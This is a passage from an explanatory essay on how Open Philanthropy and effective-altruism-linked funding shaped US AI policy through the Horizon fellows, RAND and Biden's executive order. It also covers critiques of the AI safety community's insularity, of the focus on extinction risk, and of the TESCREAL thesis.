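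Ahmed's most specific complaint is about disclosure. When asked whether the community had anything like the rules that make scientists declare money from tobacco companies, she said that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum users suggest that a project leave out or play down its connection to EA. This fits Gleiberman's findings on early recruitment, though a few forum posts can't show how common the practice is.

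### Horizon fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, government departments or think tanks. Most of its early fellows had a background in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

In October 2023 the news site Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Three senators who led the work on AI for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a senator who wanted to require companies to get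 a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for congressional fellows, and other groups do so too. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest. He said fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder wants a particular policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

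Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme has no policy goals, doesn't select people for their beliefs about long-term risk and doesn't steer them to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

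Bordelon showed that the fellows had access. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation, and photographs placed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI. But he doesn't identify any bill text that a fellow was responsible for. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Another senator's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Researchers could measure the fellows' influence by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

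The charge grew as others repeated it. In a newsletter for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Yet Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Visitors there could easily see where a fellow worked, but would have found it harder to learn who had paid for the fellowship and what else that donor wanted.

### RAND and Biden's order on AI

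Bordelon's article also covered the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both sums.

Also in April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several people at another group of policy organisations a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said that the document wasn't final and that strict rules stop funders from influencing RAND's conclusions.

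A second Politico story followed in December, about the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, summarised it for a Politico newsletter as having found RAND's "fingerprints" on the order. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* describes RAND's researchers as important in shaping the order's requirements for AI developers, including new rules on what companies had to report to the government. An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks that the conservative site Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities, and called this an "influence operation".

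RAND doesn't seem to have hidden its part in drafting Biden's executive order. In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with the draft days before Biden signed it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that a RAND spokesperson told Politico that the organisation exists to research important subjects and share that research.

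The order is an actual policy that RAND helped write, so it is much better evidence of influence than the Horizon placements. It is weaker evidence that donors influenced the policy. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND, so officials might have asked for their advice even if RAND had received no grant. Open Philanthropy may also have chosen RAND because Matheny already shared its view of the risks.

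Journalists reported at the time that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, bringing the total to about $26 million. Matheny divided the October money among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a general research fund. The gift came in the same month as the order, but nothing in that list suggests that the money paid for drafting it.

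RAND was one of several think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded, received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. CSET told Bordelon that it had complete control over its research and recommendations.

### Attacks from the right

Conservatives soon took up the story. When Paul Christiano got a job at NIST, the government's standards agency, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called his hiring the latest step in an "infiltration" by effective altruists. In September 2024 Senator Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in Biden's AI executive order and to name every employee, researcher or consultant who had worked with the government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry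 Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

Cruz believed that AI companies were using fellows to shape the rules from inside the government and keep out competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who criticised the network in Bordelon's article, also feared that licensing would protect the biggest companies. But she wanted Congress to address bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, while Cruz attacked the order's "woke" safety standards and thought it would discourage innovation. Their agreement that the network helped large companies is therefore striking, but both relied mostly on the same published links between donors and firms.

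After Trump returned to office, the argument moved to computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* tied Horizon to the debate over limits on chip exports to China. Effective altruists tend to favour the limits, as do many conservatives who worry about China's military. A fellow's support for the limits is therefore weak evidence of who influenced her.

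The paper's later article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, reported that two Biden officials, Matheny and Buchanan, had ties to CSET while they were in government. It cautioned that these ties didn't mean CSET or its donors were dictating the officials' opinions. Many of the attacks left out this caution.

By 2026 effective altruism had become a target of the Trump administration, and Anthropic's listing that November revived the argument about money. Critics had long inferred a financial motive from Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's marriage. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares gave critics a much larger example of a financial interest, but it also weakens the founders' personal motive. If a new law made a founder's stake worth $10 million more, she would keep $2 million and charities would get the rest.

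### Do shared funders produce shared opinions?

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people close to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who train, find funding and publish within a small community. Many live together, date one another or have friends at the companies they study. METR, for example, has hired former employees of AI companies, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. It began as part of a research group founded by Christiano, who had previously worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

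The field moves quickly because it is so close-knit. Alex Altair, who recently hired researchers for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Academic conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, and the head of one research group compared three months in AI to three years elsewhere. A researcher who expects superintelligence soon may reasonably post her results on LessWrong instead.

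The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, keep rediscovering known methods. Another group of academics compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the animals' behaviour.

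In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length. This was a small pilot that he coded by himself, and its margin of error allows the true share of independently checked papers to be as high as 28%. He didn't code ordinary AI papers for comparison, so the result can't show that safety research is checked less often.

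A shared vocabulary could also make people think alike. Hendrix recalled that Schumer asked everyone at one Senate meeting for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI causes a disaster. The question makes people discuss AI in terms of catastrophe, although anyone who sees no danger can still answer "zero".

Defenders reply that members of the community disagree about almost everything. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that AI seizing power is the main threat. This evidence comes from inside the community, since the interviews appeared on the website of FAR AI, a research group for which Open Philanthropy had recommended a $2.4 million grant. Still, Yudkowsky's arguments with Open Philanthropy's staff show that the disagreement is real.

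People can disagree widely while their views still cover only part of the possible range. The judges in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest disagreed widely about the risk from AGI, but even the least worried of them were far more concerned than a typical superforecaster. Part of the gap is due to the judges estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters estimated only the chance of extinction.

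None of this shows that funders cause the agreement. They may choose people who already agree with them, or people may agree because the arguments are good. Comparing what researchers published before and after their first grant would help separate these explanations.

Researchers may also depend less on one donor than before. Transformer counted more than $205 million from Coefficient since January 2024 for work on advanced AI. But the LessWrong post *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. If those figures are right, a researcher who offends Coefficient can seek funding elsewhere. They may still encounter some of the same people, since Christiano, for example, moved from the nonprofit world to a government AI centre.

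### Does extinction risk crowd out present harms?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained to Bordelon how this could happen. Congress focuses on a technology only briefly, he said, so people who want a law may get just one chance. If politicians use it on a danger that never arrives, they will have done nothing about AI systems that already discriminate or spread misinformation. Ahmed told Hendrix something similar, adding that people have already proposed testable solutions to many present problems.

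RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on current harms, also takes long-term risks seriously, but it thinks AGI gets too much attention while existing models urgently need regulation. Lazar and Nelson note in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies say they are investing heavily in AI safety research even as they cut their work on "trust and safety", which deals with abuse of their products.

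The dispute is partly about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple idea that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research, which would include a study of biased hiring software. They find, however, that this idea conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations use the term. A politician who promises money for "AI safety" can therefore please both camps at first but later disappoint one of them.

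Surveys can test part of the claim. Researchers could show some people an article about extinction and others an unrelated one, then ask both groups how much they worry about bias or privacy. If the first group worried less, that would support the critics. But the survey would measure the public's concerns, while Venkatasubramanian's argument is about Congress's limited time.

The policy record is mixed on whether the focus on extinction displaced work on present harms. Venkatasubramanian himself had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Cruz's complaint about "woke" standards in Biden's order also suggests that the order still addressed discrimination alongside RAND's reporting rules.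 But Raji thought the civil rights groups were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Bordelon's article names no bill on present harms that failed because of the focus on extinction, though that focus may have kept some bills from being written, which would be hard to detect.

### Whose interests the ideas serve

The broadest attack is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in the same issue of First Monday as Ahmed's study. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Torres is a philosopher who belonged for ten years to the movement they both criticise. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities.

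Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the race to build AGI, and that they descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive among the people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility. They want engineers to build AI for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of machines meant to do everything.

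Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions in AI, but not why anyone founded a company to build AGI. DeepMind's founders, for instance, had already spent time among people who thought superintelligence would be the turning point of history. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor, which supports this argument. Torres's further claim that nobody would otherwise be talking about AGI now is much harder to support, because computers would have become more powerful anyway and other people could have had the idea.

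Torres also objects that some longtermists use "humanity" to include any descendants who matter morally, even a new species or machines. People could then all disappear without "human extinction" occurring, as long as suitable successors replaced them. This definition would surprise most people who sign a petition against extinction. The 2022 forecasting tournament avoided the problem by counting the people left alive.

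In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the label is informative and calls TESCREALism a loosely connected group of beliefs. The essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine on subjects related to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave the magazine a grant of about $1.1 million, but the objection doesn't depend on that funding. A criticism of people who want to leave their bodies behind may not apply to someone who funds AI safety because she fears for her children. It also leaves out the many effective altruists who care most about poverty or animals.

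The link to eugenics has a similar weakness. An idea with ugly origins can still be right, and it can attract people who know nothing about those origins. Torres accepts that many employees of AI companies reject these visions of the future or have never heard of them. To show that old prejudices still shape AI systems, Gebru and Torres would need to connect specific decisions at AI companies to people who hold those prejudices.

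The charge that safety rules serve rich technologists is easier to test on a specific proposal, such as licensing AI development. Raji expected licences to favour companies that could afford the paperwork, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies and spare small ones, which build less dangerous systems. Both effects are possible. A $10 million licence, for example, would be a small expense for a company worth billions, but it could stop a start-up from building a competing model. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

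Some effective altruists have a related worry about their own funders. In the EA Forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns to pause AI because such campaigns could reduce their influence. A funder that turns down a campaign for that reason helps the AI companies, even if it owns no shares in them and wants them to slow down.
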